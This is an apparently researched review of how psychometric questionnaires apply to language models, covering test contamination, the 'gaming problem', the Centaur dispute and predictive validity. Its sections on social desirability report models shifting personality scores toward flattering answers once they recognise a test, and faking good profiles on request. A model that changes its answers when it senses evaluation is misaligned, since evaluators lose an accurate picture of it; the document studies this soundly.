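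This is better evidence of stable differences than a personality profile, because a general preference for high or low numbers can't produce it. But a habit of using more of the scale might. The third model in the example may rate storms and velvet differently only because it spreads all its ratings more widely. The equation has no term for this, so the difference shows up as idiosyncrasy. Adding a term for each model's spread would show how much of the 16.9 percent remains.

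The prompts could matter too, since the study mostly used a single wording for each quality. Kriegmair and Wulff say it is still open whether the differences between models persist in richer contexts or predict what the models do elsewhere. Even if they do, they would not be evidence of human traits. The models' average ratings correlated with published human ratings at only 0.48 to 0.67, which the researchers take as a sign that models partly represent word meanings in their own way.

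## Tests and human answers in the training data

Balancing forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items protects a score against a habit of agreeing, but not against test exposure, which is the presence of a test's items, scoring rules or typical answers in a model's training data. The text of the Big Five Inventory, for example, appears in research papers and on public websites, so it can easily end up in training data. Test exposure makes a human-like answer harder to interpret, and how much harder depends on what the model has learned.

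A model that has seen the exact wording of a statement from a neuroticism scale, such as "I worry about things", may be able to recognize that it is taking a personality test, but the wording alone doesn't determine its answer. If the model has also learned the scoring key, it can work out that agreement raises the neuroticism score, and can adjust its answers to score high or low. If it has learned the published norms as well, it can adjust its answers toward the human average, and a score close to that average may show only that it has memorized a number.

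A model can also learn how people talk about worry from novels, forums and textbooks, without seeing a questionnaire. It could then fill in a new scale, and its answers would be consistent with each other, because people who worry a lot in those texts also tend to sleep badly and expect the worst. Even if researchers write new items with no published key or norms, those items will still overlap with what people have said about worry.

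### Do models know the questionnaires?

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four questionnaires: the 44-item Big Five Inventory, a 40-item questionnaire about values, a questionnaire about moral judgement, and the Short Dark Triad, which covers narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness.

To test recall, the researchers gave a model only the name of a questionnaire and the number of an item, and asked for the exact text. Software measured how close the reply was in meaning to the original. They also asked for missing keywords, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved". To test knowledge of the scoring key, they asked which trait an item measures and how many points each answer earns. Finally, they named a target score and asked for the answer that would produce it. The table gives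 averages over the four questionnaires.

| Task | GPT-5 | Average of 21 models | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of recalled item to the original | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.32 (a definition of the trait) |
| Missing keywords supplied | 79% | 39% | 16 to 41% (low-scoring models, by questionnaire) |
| Matching items to traits (1 is perfect) | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.2 (guessing, Big Five) |
| Error in points per answer | 0.01 | 0.44 | 1.60 (guessing, five-point scale) |
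| Error in reaching a target score | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.73 (guessing, five-point scale) |

Han and colleagues conclude that popular questionnaires are strongly contaminated, but their results for the average model support a weaker claim. The items it recalled were no closer to the originals than a short definition of the trait would have been. A model could also score high on the other tasks without having seen the questionnaires, since anyone who knows what extraversion means can tell that "is talkative" belongs to it and that a very extraverted person would agree with that item.

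The evidence is much stronger for some individual models. On the Big Five Inventory, GPT-5 reached a similarity of 0.67, about twice the baseline, and supplied 84 percent of the missing keywords. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.53 and 67 percent, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 0.21 and 19 percent. A low similarity doesn't rule out exposure, because a model might reproduce all 44 statements but in the wrong order. Researchers therefore need to check the model and questionnaire they plan to use.

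None of these tasks covers the norms. A researcher could test a model's recall of them by asking for each trait's mean and standard deviation and comparing its replies with the published tables. But a model that can reproduce the norms won't necessarily answer in line with them, just as being able to reach any target score doesn't mean it will steer its answers toward one. Han and colleagues leave the effect of exposure on the scores to later work.

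*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) comes closer to measuring such an effect. The researchers rewrote all 84 items of the Big Five Inventory and the values questionnaire to make it less obvious what they measured, but kept the answer options and the direction of scoring. The intended trait accounted for 49 percent of the variation in the models' answers to the original Big Five items, but only 24 percent for the rewritten ones, and this share fell in all eight models. For values, it fell from 53 to 43 percent overall, and in only five of the eight models.

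This suggests that the models' tidy personality profiles depend partly on how obvious it is what an item is about. It doesn't show that the models had memorised the items, because the rewriting removed both familiar wording and obvious clues to the meaning. The new items may also measure the traits less well, which could be tested by comparing people's answers to both versions. Instruction tuning seems to contribute too, since it strengthened the pattern on the original items in all four pairs of models compared, from 42 to 61 percent on average. It had a smaller effect on the rewritten items.

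### Answers that change when a model recognises a test

People often answer personality questionnaires in ways that make them look good, a tendency called social desirability bias. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) tested eight models for this bias by varying how many items of a 100-item Big Five questionnaire each model saw at once. They put each batch of items in a new conversation. A personality test is hard to recognize from one item but fairly obvious from twenty. The table shows how GPT-4's scores changed with the number of items.

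| Trait | One item at a time | 20 items at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Every score moved in the direction people generally prefer, by 1.20 standard deviations on average. A shift of that size would take a person from the 50th percentile to about the 88th. The other models' scores also shifted between one item and ten, with changes ranging from 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4.

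The researchers also gave the models five random items and asked where they came from. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for PaLM 2 and 45 percent for GPT-3.5. Recognition alone doesn't determine the size of the shift. The two Claude 3 models shifted by only 0.62 and 0.29 standard deviations, while GPT-3.5 shifted by 0.48 despite recognising the survey less often.

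Memorised wording is an unlikely explanation, because paraphrased items produced a similar shift. Changing the item order or the temperature made little difference. A growing habit of agreeing can't be the whole explanation, because reverse-keying every item should then have reversed the shift. Instead, the shift shrank to 0.54 standard deviations, less than half the original figure, so the wording of the items clearly matters.

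When 20 items are shown at once, the model may also continue the pattern of the answers it has just given. Salecha and colleagues partly addressed this by telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test. Its scores then became more flattering even when it was shown only one item, but only about as much as when it was shown five items without being told. Consistency with earlier answers may therefore explain some of the larger shift at 20 items.

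People in norm groups usually see the whole questionnaire and know what kind of test it is, so human averages already include some self-flattery. Showing a model the full questionnaire is therefore closer to how the norms were collected than giving it one item at a time, even if the one-at-a-time answers seem more honest. The choice of method can change scores a great deal, as it did for ChatGPT's worry score in the therapy-style study, so researchers should report the results of both.

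*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models played 50 invented characters with known Big Five profiles, answering once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. On an ordinary rating scale, the second instruction shifted scores in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait.

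This shows that the newer models can fake a good profile on request, but not that they do so unprompted, which the earlier study examined. The two studies' effect sizes aren't comparable either, because Okada and colleagues divided the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts across characters. Even a small shift therefore counts as large if it is nearly the same for every character.

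Their study also tested a remedy. Instead of rating single statements, the models compared two statements about different traits and indicated how much better one of them fitted. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had first rated each statement's desirability from 1 to 9, and paired statements differed by at most 0.18, so neither was the obviously better choice. Only 4 of the 45 shifts remained statistically significant, but the scores reflected the characters' intended profiles somewhat less accurately. Part of that loss may come from having less data, since 60 statements give 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

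A model's answers can shift toward what looks better even without an instruction to fake. On the suicide questionnaire, Wang and colleagues found that 71 percent of the changes went in the healthier direction in a job-interview scenario and 88 percent in a counselling scenario. On the Big Five, about 60 percent went in the expected direction, which is not far from an even split. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) also cites evidence that models' answers avoid less respectable values, such as hedonism, when the question is direct but express them when the prompt is indirect.

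### The gaming problem

Even if a model's training data contains no questionnaires, it usually includes a great deal of writing about human feelings. The philosophers Andrews and Birch call the resulting difficulty the "gaming problem" in *To know if we’ve created sentient AI*, an essay carried in full by YFile (2023), a York University news site. Their argument is about sentience, the capacity to feel, but it also applies to anxiety or extraversion.

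Researchers treat some animal behaviours as markers of pain, such as nursing a wound or giving up something the animal values to escape a harmful stimulus once it becomes severe. When an animal shows many of these markers, they are good evidence of pain because the animal doesn't know the list and can't be copying it. A language model, by contrast, learns from text that records what people say about their feelings and which descriptions other people find believable. Because it is built to write what a person might write, it can produce a convincing report of fear whether or not it feels any, and without intending to deceive. Andrews and Birch conclude that a marker open to this kind of imitation "loses its evidential value".

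They illustrate how far the problem reaches with an imaginary chatbot. Asked for an advertisement for a soldering iron, it replies that it would rather convince the user of its sentience. The reply would seem to come from nowhere, but their own essay contains it and will end up in training data. The problem also extends beyond language. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that grimaces when a trainee doctor presses too hard. Grimacing is a good marker of pain in people, but the robot is just programmed to do it in response to pressure.

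Training on human text can weaken a marker without removing all its value as evidence. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) argues in Bayesian terms that optimising a system for human-like conversation can make talk about inner states more probable even if the system has none. Suppose a system that feels fear has a 60 percent chance of reporting fear, and a system that doesn't has a 1 percent chance. The likelihood ratio is 60. If training on human text raises the second figure to 50 percent, the ratio falls to 1.2, and the report is still evidence, but very weak evidence.

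One proposed remedy is to keep the relevant text out of the training data. Before today's chatbots existed, Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner suggested testing whether an AI intuitively understands philosophical ideas about the mind. Birch later pointed out that this test assumes the AI hasn't read what people say about their minds. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto"*, a post on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, replies that developers are learning to filter training data and may come to rely more on artificially generated text, which they could keep free of such discussions.

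Filtering the training data would work well against test exposure, because a questionnaire's items, key and norms are specific texts that developers could remove. Filtering out text about feelings is much harder. A model needs to have read about pain to understand a question about it, and reading about toothaches and stubbed toes would already teach it a good deal about how people in pain talk. Developers could remove only the philosophical debates, but the model could still answer most questionnaires from the ordinary talk that remained.

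Andrews and Birch prefer markers that a model can't learn from text, such as the kinds of computation it performs. To find such markers, they propose looking for features shared by animals in which sentience may have evolved independently, such as octopuses, crabs and mammals. They admit that current theories of consciousness can't yet identify these features, because the theories rest on evidence from humans and don't distinguish what is essential to consciousness from what happens to be true of us. Meditations on Digital Minds suggests that behaviour could become more useful as evidence, because researchers may one day be able to inspect a model's internal workings and tell which behaviour comes from mimicry.

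A test can also avoid asking about feelings. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) had nine models play a game in which choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. With no penalty, every model chose 3 in all 50 runs. The researchers then told the models that choosing 3 would also cause a moment of pain, rated from 1 to 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly kept choosing 3 when the pain was mild and switched once it passed a threshold. For Claude, each additional point of pain cut the odds of choosing 3 by 94 percent.

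When animals make such trade-offs, it is some evidence that they feel pain. But the models only read a sentence about a shock, and human writing shows that people will put up with mild pain for a reward and avoid severe pain. The game therefore doesn't rely on self-report, but it still has the gaming problem. Keeling and colleagues draw a suitably modest conclusion, that some models may represent in detail how pain and pleasure motivate people.

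### People also learn from other people

Children learn the word "worry" from adults, and adults learn what anxious people are like from books and conversation. If learning from others disqualified an answer, it would disqualify ours too. *Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) makes a related argument about an imaginary AI whose behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's. We judge other people to be conscious from how they behave, without requiring some further hidden factor that we couldn't verify in them anyway. The paper argues that it is therefore inconsistent to require that factor of the AI.

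The objection is right that a learned answer can still be good evidence. A child who learned "it hurts" from a parent says it after hurting a knee and stops when the pain goes away, so the phrase carries information about the knee. But people also use learned words without the matching state. An actor can play an anxious character, and a job applicant who knows the scoring key can hide anxiety. We give their answers less weight because the answers may not match their actual state, and we should give a model's answers less weight for the same reason.

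We judge whether other people have feelings by more than their behaviour. Their brains and bodies are similar to ours, so the starting odds are better than for a language model. We can therefore treat the same answer differently depending on whether a person or a model gives it, without being inconsistent, though this doesn't prove that a perfect mimic would feel nothing.

### Learning a disposition or its description

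Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, sets two conditions for treating a model's statement about itself as evidence of what it reports. The statement must be about the model that produces it, and the state it reports must be among its causes. A child's "it hurts" meets both conditions. A chatbot's diary entry about an ordinary human day fails the first, because the chatbot isn't the "I" who lived through that day. If a model says "I am calm" only because its training examples contain that sentence, the statement fails the second condition, even if it is true.

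Šekrst traced how statements about consciousness enter two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers published their training data and intermediate versions. Standard denials of consciousness were almost absent from the large collections of general text but common in the small set of example dialogues used for instruction tuning. For OLMo 2, those dialogues totaled about 0.6 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in the first stage of training. Further training on preferred answers then suppressed most claims to be conscious. When Šekrst removed the hidden formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak, the tuned models largely went back to answering as they had before tuning.

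Šekrst therefore rejects the claims and the denials as evidence, since both came from the training examples. The same reasoning applies to a model that describes itself as calm and conscientious. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and developers shape the character of today's chatbots with far more training, so the details may not carry over.

A model has learned a disposition if it tends to act in a certain way when the occasion arises, even when nobody mentions the trait. It has learned a description if it can say what someone with that disposition would do or how they would fill in a questionnaire. For example, a model that knows only the description of conscientiousness can agree with "I pay attention to details" and then give a sum it never checked, whereas a conscientious model checks its calculations without being asked.

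Researchers could train two copies of the same model to test whether its conscientiousness score reflects how it works or only what it has learned to say about itself. They would train the first on many examples of carefully checked work, with no text that calls the model careful, and the second on statements that the model is careful, with no examples of such work. If the first copy's score rose, its answers would seem to follow from how it works, since its training never described it as careful. If the second copy's score rose while its work stayed as careless as before, the questionnaire would be measuring only what the model had learned to say about itself.

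The second copy might also become more careful. Developers rely on a similar effect when they train a model on a written description of the character they want it to have. If the description did make the copy more careful, its having learned this from text would no longer be a reason to dismiss its answers.

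## Rewording, errors and behaviour as tests of similarity

Few researchers can retrain a model to find out why it answers as people do, but they can change the test. A well-chosen change should remove a match that comes only from familiar wording or typical replies, but not one that comes from a shared trait or way of thinking. Researchers have reworded items, compared the mistakes of people and models, and checked test scores against what models do in ordinary tasks.

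### Small changes in wording

Dillion and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with people's at 0.95. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the model was reacting to familiar phrases. They changed a few words, sometimes only one letter, in each of 30 of these scenarios, which altered the meaning but left the text nearly the same. For example, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". If models judge such cases as people do, their ratings should change when people's do.

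The 374 human participants, all in the United States, each rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions, ten times each. One of them was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained to predict people's choices in psychological experiments. With the rewording, people's average rating for the beard scenario rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. People approved of a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) and disapproved of one to free rightfully convicted prisoners (−1.35). GPT-4o-mini rated the two campaigns 3.86 and 3.81.

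| Respondents | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | Correlation between own ratings of the two versions | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

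The near-perfect match on the original scenarios mainly shows that the models can tell good deeds from bad ones. Sixteen of the scenarios describe clearly good deeds and 14 describe clearly bad ones, with average human ratings of about 3.0 and −2.7. A program that rated every good deed 4 and every bad deed −4 would also correlate with human ratings at 0.99.

For the reworded scenarios, a program that simply repeated people's ratings of the originals would reach a correlation of 0.54. Neither GPT model beat this baseline, while Llama and Centaur did slightly better and moved their ratings about half as far as people did. After a correction for multiple comparisons, Llama's and Centaur's ratings of the two versions were also not significantly more alike than people's. Schröder and colleagues then used a different test and found that these two models' ratings changed differently from people's.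 The evidence against similarity is therefore strong for the GPT models and weaker for the other two.

People disagreed more about the reworded scenarios, but this can't explain the drop, because with about 187 raters per version and a typical standard deviation of 2.3, the standard error of a human average is only about 0.17. A tendency to rate anything that sounds harmful as bad doesn't explain it either, because the models also kept rating deeds as good after the rewording had made them no longer good. However, all four models are old, and the experiment would be easy to repeat with current ones.

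Matching verdicts can also hide differences in how respondents understand a case. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), people and five models judged someone who disclosed something through different channels, and rated that person's motives. The models broadly reproduced several patterns in the human judgements, but they rated the disclosure as more prosocial and less hostile than people did. In four of the five models, competitive motives were also less strongly connected to judgements of moral character than they were in people.

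### The dispute over Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues present Centaur as a model of human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They trained it on transcripts of 160 experiments with about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices. Each transcript gives the instructions, then what a participant saw, chose and received on each trial. Centaur learned to predict only the choices.

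The researchers scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the option a participant chose. The table shows e raised to the power of minus this average, which is a typical value of p. Psychologists had developed the cognitive models for particular tasks.

| What was new to Centaur | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
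| Participants only | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Cover story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Task structure (a third option added) | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Subject (logical reasoning) | 19% | 15% | none |

If Centaur had only memorised its training experiments, its advantage over Llama should have disappeared when the experiment changed. It persisted in all three cases, and Centaur also did well on six further experiments outside its training data.

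Binz and colleagues then let Centaur play on its own by feeding its choices back into the transcript. In the horizon task, players choose between two slot machines and have either one or six free choices. Centaur earned about as many points as people (54.12 compared with 52.78) and explored the less familiar machine to a similar degree. In another study, it correctly predicted human players' choices 64 percent of the time, but an artificial player's only 35 percent. The people in that study had also found the artificial player harder to predict.

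Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of a participant's choices. Centaur outperformed the cognitive models even when the prompt described no task.

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with one to output the letter J every time. A model that followed this new instruction would predict people's real choices very badly. Centaur still outperformed the cognitive models on all four tasks, both with the J instruction and with no instructions. With only the choices left, it outperformed them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions.

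The test does not support so strong a conclusion. Centaur was trained to predict which keys a participant would press, not to follow instructions in the prompt. After the false instruction, the transcript still showed a real participant pressing other keys as well as J. A person asked to predict this participant's choices would soon disregard the instruction too. Liu and Ding also found that Centaur did significantly better with the original prompt than in any of the altered conditions, so it had been using some of the information that the altered prompts lacked.

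Live Science asked the Centaur team about these findings but had received no reply when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study, told the site that the critics had "done enough to shift the burden of proof" but had not refuted the wider programme.

In a more thorough, independent version of the test, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on the same data for *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. In about thirty experiments, they kept each participant's choices and the layout of the text but replaced what the participant had seen and received with placeholders. Models that relied only on the choices and layout should still have predicted well. Instead, the change removed 75.7 percent of what the models had learned, by the researchers' measure, and their predictions fell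 below chance. The unfamiliar placeholders may have caused some of this loss, but the choice history alone is now an unlikely explanation for the models' original performance.

Oh and Gobet found less support for broad generalisation. On new participants in familiar experiments, all fourteen models outperformed the best model without this training, but only three did so on 18 new experiments. Many of the fourteen were much smaller than that model, which put them at a disadvantage, but the contrast between familiar and new experiments is still striking.

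Centaur's behaviour when it has no person's choices to follow is a more serious problem for the claim of similarity. Suppose a player chooses one slot machine for 55 rounds and then switches to the other for the last 45. A program that always predicts a repeat is right about 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but on its own it would never switch. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur play a game in which the better machine became the worse one after 50 rounds. Centaur was better than Llama at predicting the choices of another player, a standard learning program. But when making its own choices, it adapted less than Llama did, and in some runs it kept choosing the same machine to the end. It also made far more errors than people when the hidden rule changed in a card-sorting test that was not in its training data.

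Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on the horizon task and got a less favourable result than Binz and colleagues. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, and Centaur did not reproduce this difference. Binz and colleagues had compared total points and an estimate of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues compared how often players chose the better machine at each stage. Players can earn similar totals even if they choose differently along the way.

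Even perfect predictions would not settle whether Centaur works as people do. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition". Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, value the collection of experiments but dispute the model's contribution to theory. Oh and Gobet similarly say that their own models explain nothing about how a choice comes about. They suggest using the models to estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment, so that psychologists know how much a better theory could still explain.

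### Mistakes that people and models share

Shared mistakes are better evidence of a common method than shared correct answers, as the two exam candidates showed. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) looked for shared mistakes by giving problems based on short everyday stories to 142 people and 46 language models. In one story, soup is on the table, someone turns on the stove, and respondents choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The correct answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove.

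People were right only 71 percent of the time, and their answers depended on irrelevant details, which should make no difference if people solve these problems with an abstract understanding of the situation. When the story was about coffee on the table, 79 percent correctly said that it would get colder, but fewer than 1 percent did when it was about stew. Guessing can't produce a result so far below 50 percent. A second group of 70 people retried some of the problems they had got wrong and tended to repeat their mistakes.

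The models had trouble with many of the same problems as people. The researchers divided the stories into 11 categories and tested each in two ways, leaving out either the cause or the outcome. Across these 22 combinations, Gemma 4 12B's preference for the correct answer correlated with human accuracy at 0.89. In a second set of stories, which differed only in irrelevant details such as coffee or stew, the correlation was 0.40. The second test is more demanding because differences in difficulty between categories can't by themselves produce a high correlation.

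Gemma 4 12B also matched the human data best of the 46 models, so it will look somewhat more human-like than a typical one. But the other models showed the pattern too. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for the frequency of three-word sequences and for how predictable the text was to an older, smaller model, so simple word statistics don't fully explain it.

The more accurate models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 was right 87 percent of the time, and both avoided many human mistakes. If the models used a human method, becoming more accurate seems to have changed either the method or how often it fails.

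To find out where the similarity comes from, Studdiford and Lupyan examined the models' attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between words. They compared each problem with versions that changed either a detail that should not matter (a painting became a mountain) or a relation that should (north became south). By transferring a head's activity from one version to another, they measured which kind of change the head responded to. Switching off the heads that responded to irrelevant details made the models' answers much less like people's. Switching off the heads that responded to relations reduced the similarity less than switching off heads at random.

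This is good evidence that sensitivity to details causes the models' human-like answers, but part of the effect may be general damage to the network. Switching off the detail-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more than switching off random heads did, and the detail-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, while the random ones could come from any layer. Random heads from the same layers would make a better control.

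Nobody has done the corresponding experiment on people. Studdiford and Lupyan infer that people also match patterns, because their answers depend on the same details and their mistakes are consistent. But people may assume that a story wouldn't mention the stove unless it mattered to the stew. A model trained on millions of stories could learn to continue them in line with that expectation without having the process that produces it in people. The behavioural results therefore show that people and models are sensitive to the same details, but it remains a hypothesis, though a reasonable one, that people share the model's mechanism.

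### Word analogies and their predictors

In an analogy problem such as "king is to queen as man is to what?", one theory places words in a space and moves from the third word in the same direction as from the first to the second:

fourth word = second word − first word + third word

If we place king at (5, 1), queen at (5, 4) and man at (2, 1) in an invented example, adding the difference between queen and king to man gives (2, 4), where we should find "woman". The four words form a parallelogram. A simpler rule ignores the relation between the first two words and picks a word similar to the third.

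Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, used both rules to predict 26,265 human answers to 846 problems and 203,040 answers from six models. They took the coordinates from GloVe, a system that places words according to how they occur together in web text. On average, the simpler rule ranked both the human and the models' answers better. The top 0.1 percent of words it ranked for each problem included 84 percent of the human answers and 89 percent of the models' answers.

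The models' answers varied less than people's. The most common answer to a problem accounted for 85 percent of the models' answers and 64 percent of the human ones. Part of this gap comes from the sampling settings, which excluded the least likely words for the open models. The answers also differed in content. When Liu and colleagues randomly split the human answers to each problem into two halves, the average positions of the halves had a similarity of 0.898. The closest model's similarity to people was 0.825. About 59 percent of the models' distinct answers never appeared among the human ones, but there were only about 31 human answers per problem, compared with 240 from the models, so many of those words might have appeared in a larger human sample.

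These results are weak evidence of a shared process. The rules describe how words relate in ordinary text, so they should predict the answers of anyone who uses words normally. Earlier researchers had suggested that people fall back on similar words partly because they are rushed or confused. Liu and colleagues point out that the models show the same preference without time pressure. They suggest that the preference comes from the material, because the fourth word of a good analogy is often similar to the third.

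The study also tested whether the parallelogram describes a process inside the models. The researchers had 390 people rate how good the completed analogies were. The closer an analogy came to a parallelogram in GloVe's coordinates, the higher people tended to rate it, with a standardised effect of 0.193. When the researchers used the models' own internal representations instead, the effect was only 0.033 to 0.094. So a rule can predict a system's answers well without describing how the system produces them.

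### Do test scores predict behaviour?

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) tested predictive validity in 17 models. The models took three questionnaires and then did ordinary tasks in which the tendencies the questionnaires were meant to measure might appear.

| Subject | Questionnaire | Task | What counts as more of the tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
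| Sexism | Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, 22 items | Write reference letters for men and women | More stereotyped vocabulary for each sex |
| Racism | Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale, 8 items | Recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users | Better-off neighbourhoods for white users |
| Morality | Moral Foundations Questionnaire, 30 items | Give advice on dilemmas | More advice in line with a value, such as loyalty |

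The questionnaires were moderately reliable. When the researchers rephrased the items, most models were about as consistent as 144 people who answered both versions. Reversing the order of the answer options reduced consistency more. On the sexism questionnaire, Qwen 2.5 14B kept 91 percent of its answers, but Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 percent.

Scores on related questionnaires also correlated as they do in people. Models with higher racism scores tended to have higher sexism scores, with a correlation of 0.47 across 17 models (95 percent confidence interval about −0.01 to 0.78). A general tendency to reject offensive statements could also produce this correlation.

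If the questionnaires measured lasting tendencies, models with higher scores should have shown more of the same tendency in the tasks. Jung and colleagues found only weak positive or negative correlations. For sexism and racism, the correlations were negative, so models with lower questionnaire scores tended to show more bias in their letters and recommendations. One explanation they offer is that direct questions about women or Black people trigger safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. The correlations agree with Contreras's finding that most of the models' self-reports failed to predict how people rated their behaviour.

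The behaviour scores can mislead too. In the housing task, the gap between recommendations for white and Black users grew from 0.01 for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 2.37 for the largest, and from 0.86 to 3.21 in the Qwen 2.5 family. But a model can only direct white users to richer neighbourhoods if it can identify which ones are richer, so a small model may treat everyone alike because it lacks that ability. If larger models are better at identifying both richer neighbourhoods and the acceptable answers on a racism questionnaire, they will appear less prejudiced on the questionnaire and more prejudiced in the housing task, even if size has no effect on prejudice. Comparing models that identify richer neighbourhoods equally well would separate the effect of this ability from that of prejudice.

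The sexism score depends partly on grammar. The published list of "communal" words, which the researchers treat as stereotypically female, includes "her" and "him" but not "his". So "I admire her courage" contains one communal word and "I admire his courage" contains none, although the praise is the same. Removing the pronouns would show how much of the measured bias remains.

Human self-reports also predict behaviour imperfectly, so a weak correlation would not by itself set models apart from people. Jung and colleagues cite studies that found links between these attitudes and behaviour in people, but they give no effect sizes and their human participants did not do the tasks, so their results can't be used to compare the strength of the link in people and models. If the true correlation were 0.3 in both, a study of 16 models (Centaur could not follow the task instructions well enough to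 be included) would still find a negative correlation about 13 percent of the time. A single weak result is therefore compatible with a link as strong as the one in people, though a strong negative result is hard to reconcile with it.

### Which positive results would count for most

A positive result is only as good as its likelihood ratio, and these designs leave very different rival explanations in place.

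The best evidence for a trait would be questionnaire scores that predict how models of similar ability behave in tasks that look nothing like the questionnaire. A model that had only learned to give acceptable answers would score well without behaving accordingly. If the scores did predict behaviour, that would show that the models have a lasting tendency, though it might work differently in people.

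The strongest of these designs for testing whether people and a model share a process compares their uncommon mistakes on newly written problems, especially if changing a single word makes the mistakes appear or disappear in both. Experiments on the model's internal parts add to this evidence by showing what causes its mistakes. The evidence is still weaker than a successful prediction of behaviour, because the model could have learned the same expectations from human writing.

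The third test is to let the model play freely in an unfamiliar experiment. Its earlier choices affect the situations it faces later, so it can't do well by copying a person's last move. But if its developers trained it on human choices, success may only mean that it imitates those choices well.

Rewording ranks fourth because failing the test is more informative than passing it. A model that misses the difference between shaming and shaving is not judging the case as people do. Catching the difference is weaker evidence of similarity, because any competent reader would catch it. Shared predictors come last, since any two systems that use words in the usual way are likely to have them.

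## Using models to predict how people answer

A company that wants to know how its customers would answer a survey can ask a language model to answer in their place. The model doesn't need to have opinions or a personality, or to arrive at its answers as people do. Imitation of human text, which weakens the evidence for a shared trait, is useful here if it makes the predictions more accurate. But the company needs to know that the predictions are accurate for its own customers and questions. A model that predicts Americans' answers to political questions may be much worse at predicting what Japanese teenagers think of a new drink.

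### Averages, spread and individuals

A model can predict a group's average answer correctly and still be wrong about nearly everyone in the group. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) therefore distinguishes three levels of accuracy. Item-mean fidelity requires only that the average prediction for each item match the average human answer. Distributional fidelity also requires the predictions to have the same spread and shape as the human answers. Individual fidelity further requires each person's predicted answer to differ from the average in the same way as their actual answer.

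In this invented example, four people rate two statements from 1 to 5, and a model predicts their ratings.

| | "I like parties": own answer | Prediction | "I talk a lot": own answer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Cleo | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Dan | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

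The model gets both averages exactly right, but its predictions vary too little. Among the four people, those who like parties also talk a lot (the correlation is 0.95), but the model's predictions for the two statements are uncorrelated. Its predictions for each statement are also uncorrelated with the four people's answers.

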